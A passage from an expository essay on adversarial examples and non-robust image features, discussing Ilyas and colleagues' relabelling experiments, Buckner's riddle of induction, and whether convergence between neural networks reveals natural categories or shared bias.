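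They define a feature as any number calculated from a picture. Suppose the label *y* is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and we shift the feature *f* so that its average over the pictures is 0. The feature is useful if the average of *y* × *f* is above 0. It is robust if that average stays above 0 even when an adversary makes the most damaging small change to every picture. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. The shape of an animal's ears is probably robust, since nobody can alter it without making a visible change.

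Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify pictures by building a training set in which only those features reliably predicted the label.

1. Train an ordinary classifier on photographs of ten kinds of thing, including dogs and cats.
2. Take a photograph of a dog and choose a wrong label for it, such as "cat".
3. Alter the photograph slightly until the classifier calls it a cat. A person still sees a dog.
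4. Store the altered photograph with the label "cat", and treat every other training photograph in the same way.
5. Train a new classifier on this set alone, and test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

In one version they chose the wrong labels at random, and in another they followed a fixed scheme, for example labelling every dog a "cat" and every cat a "ship". They repeated both with a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

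| Training set | Correct on the ten kinds | Correct on reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, wrong labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, wrong labels by a fixed scheme | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing among the ten kinds would be right 10% of the time. The random version is open to some doubt, because the researcher Gabriel Goh found that the alterations leaked a little information that people could see. The fixed scheme addresses that doubt. Its training set fits both "things that look like dogs are 'cats'" and "things with the hidden cat pattern are 'cats'". A classifier that projected the first rule would call every ordinary dog a cat. The new classifier was right more than four times as often as guessing would be, so it must often have projected the hidden pattern.

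Different networks also tend to find the same hidden patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-scheme set. The better a design then did on ordinary photographs, the more often pictures altered to fool the original classifier also fooled networks of that design. So these networks converge on categories that no human would project, and convergence among machines does not guarantee that their categories match ours.

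Later work has narrowed the claim. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not fool other networks and that teach a new network nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one set of weights, and distinguishes them from cases that exploit features of the data. Those features may be less alien than they first appeared. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) sets a stricter standard of usefulness, that a network should be able to learn good general representations from these features alone, and concludes that they do not meet it. None of this explains away the 43.7%, but a pattern that helps with one set of labels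 may be of little use for anything else.

### Buckner's deeper riddle

The philosopher Cameron Buckner took up these results in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*. Quine's appeal to natural selection gives us a reason to rely on the similarities we notice, but no reason to think the ones we miss are unprojectible. Buckner suggests that progress in some sciences may depend on features that no human can grasp. His main example is protein folding, where the program AlphaFold beat methods that scientists understood much better, perhaps by using complicated patterns spanning the whole length of a protein.

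This problem differs from Goodman's because the hidden patterns have led to successful predictions without help from the categories people use. With these patterns, the network has correctly sorted photographs it had never seen. Before *t*, every successful prediction made with "grue" could also be made with "green". The network's success justifies some trust in the hidden patterns, but how far that trust should extend is still an open question.

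Buckner's answer depends on distinguishing between signal, noise and artefacts. Noise is useless for predicting new cases, and Ilyas and colleagues show that these features are not just noise. But a useful feature may still be an artefact, produced by the method of observation. A lens flare in a photograph is a good guide to where the light came from, but there was no flare in the scene. Buckner used to get a visual migraine, with a jagged blind spot, whenever he cycled through a certain German forest in bright sun. The blind spot was a perfect sign that he was in that forest, but it was not a property of the forest.

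We also cannot dismiss a feature as an artefact just because we cannot perceive it. Many birds have a fourth type of colour-detecting cell, and plumage that looks dull to us may have a striking pattern to them. Whether something is an artefact can also depend on our purposes. For example, a film director may want lens flares in a shot.

Buckner recommends telling the cases apart by finding out which features each network design tends to produce, and by checking whether the same feature appears when researchers use very different methods. He also suggests intervening. Curing the migraine would not change the forest, but if altering a pattern in a protein made the protein fold as predicted, the pattern would not be a mere artefact. With photographs, painting a hidden cat pattern onto a picture of a dog does not turn the dog into a cat, but neither does painting on a cat's ears, so the failure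 does not show that the pattern is an artefact. The test requires changing the animal itself, and the image experiments changed only pictures.

### A discovery or a shared bias?

Agreement between two networks can be weak evidence that their categories are natural if the networks share data and design. Suppose they have a 90% chance of agreeing if the categories are natural and, because of what they share, an 80% chance if they are not. Their agreement then multiplies the odds that the categories are natural by only 90/80, or 1.125.

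The networks in these studies have much in common, including training data shaped by people, who wrote the captions and chose what to photograph. Huh and colleagues offer colour as an example of convergence, since text and photographs both yield a layout of colours that resembles human perception. But the text came from people who see colours that way, and ordinary cameras record three bands of light because human eyes have three types of colour-detecting cell, so neither source captures colour as birds see it. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, found that networks are more alike when their training data or tasks overlap, and most alike when both do.

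Models' design also affects how similar they are. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models before and after training. The models were more alike before training, both by average CKA (0.864 before, 0.612 after) and by a nearest-neighbour score (0.592 before, 0.435 after). Usama and Chang infer that the similarity left after training is a residue of shared design and shared data. The figures don't establish this, because training could have erased one kind of similarity and built up another. The models also agreed more on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830), except in mathematics, so agreement is a poor sign of being right.

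*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) reports that models of molecules, materials and proteins learn more similar representations as they improve, even when their designs and forms of input differ. Unlike photographs, molecules are not framed to suit the human eye, so this is better evidence for naturalness than similar results from photographs and captions. But chemists still chose what to record and how to describe it, so the models do not provide fully independent evidence.

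Similarity scores also don't show what a representation is *about*. A network's internal state might represent green or grue, and data from before *t* fit both. Two networks with a perfect similarity score could therefore both represent grue. Philosophers call this ambiguity the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlation-based measures cannot solve it.

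A better experiment would use a simulated world in which the experimenters know what causes what. They could make one version in which a stone's colour determines whether it floats, and another in which stones float if they are grue, so that green stones float before *t* and blue ones afterwards. The learners would need to differ as much as possible in design and sensors, receive no text or labels from people, and train on stones from both periods. The experimenters would then make one change at a time.

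| What changes | If the learners have found the world's own categories | If they share a bias |
|---|---|---|
| The world, while the learners stay the same | Their common categories change with it | Their common categories stay the same |
| The learners, while the world stays the same | Their common categories stay the same | Their common categories change |

Real networks would probably show some of each, and the experiment would measure how much of each. None of the studies above includes the full experiment, though Li, Vu and colleagues varied two of the things that networks share.

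The experiment works only because the learners see stones from both periods. If training stopped before *t*, the two simulated worlds would supply identical data, so a given learner would end up with the same categories in both. If every learner had settled on "green", they would all be right in one world and wrong in the other.
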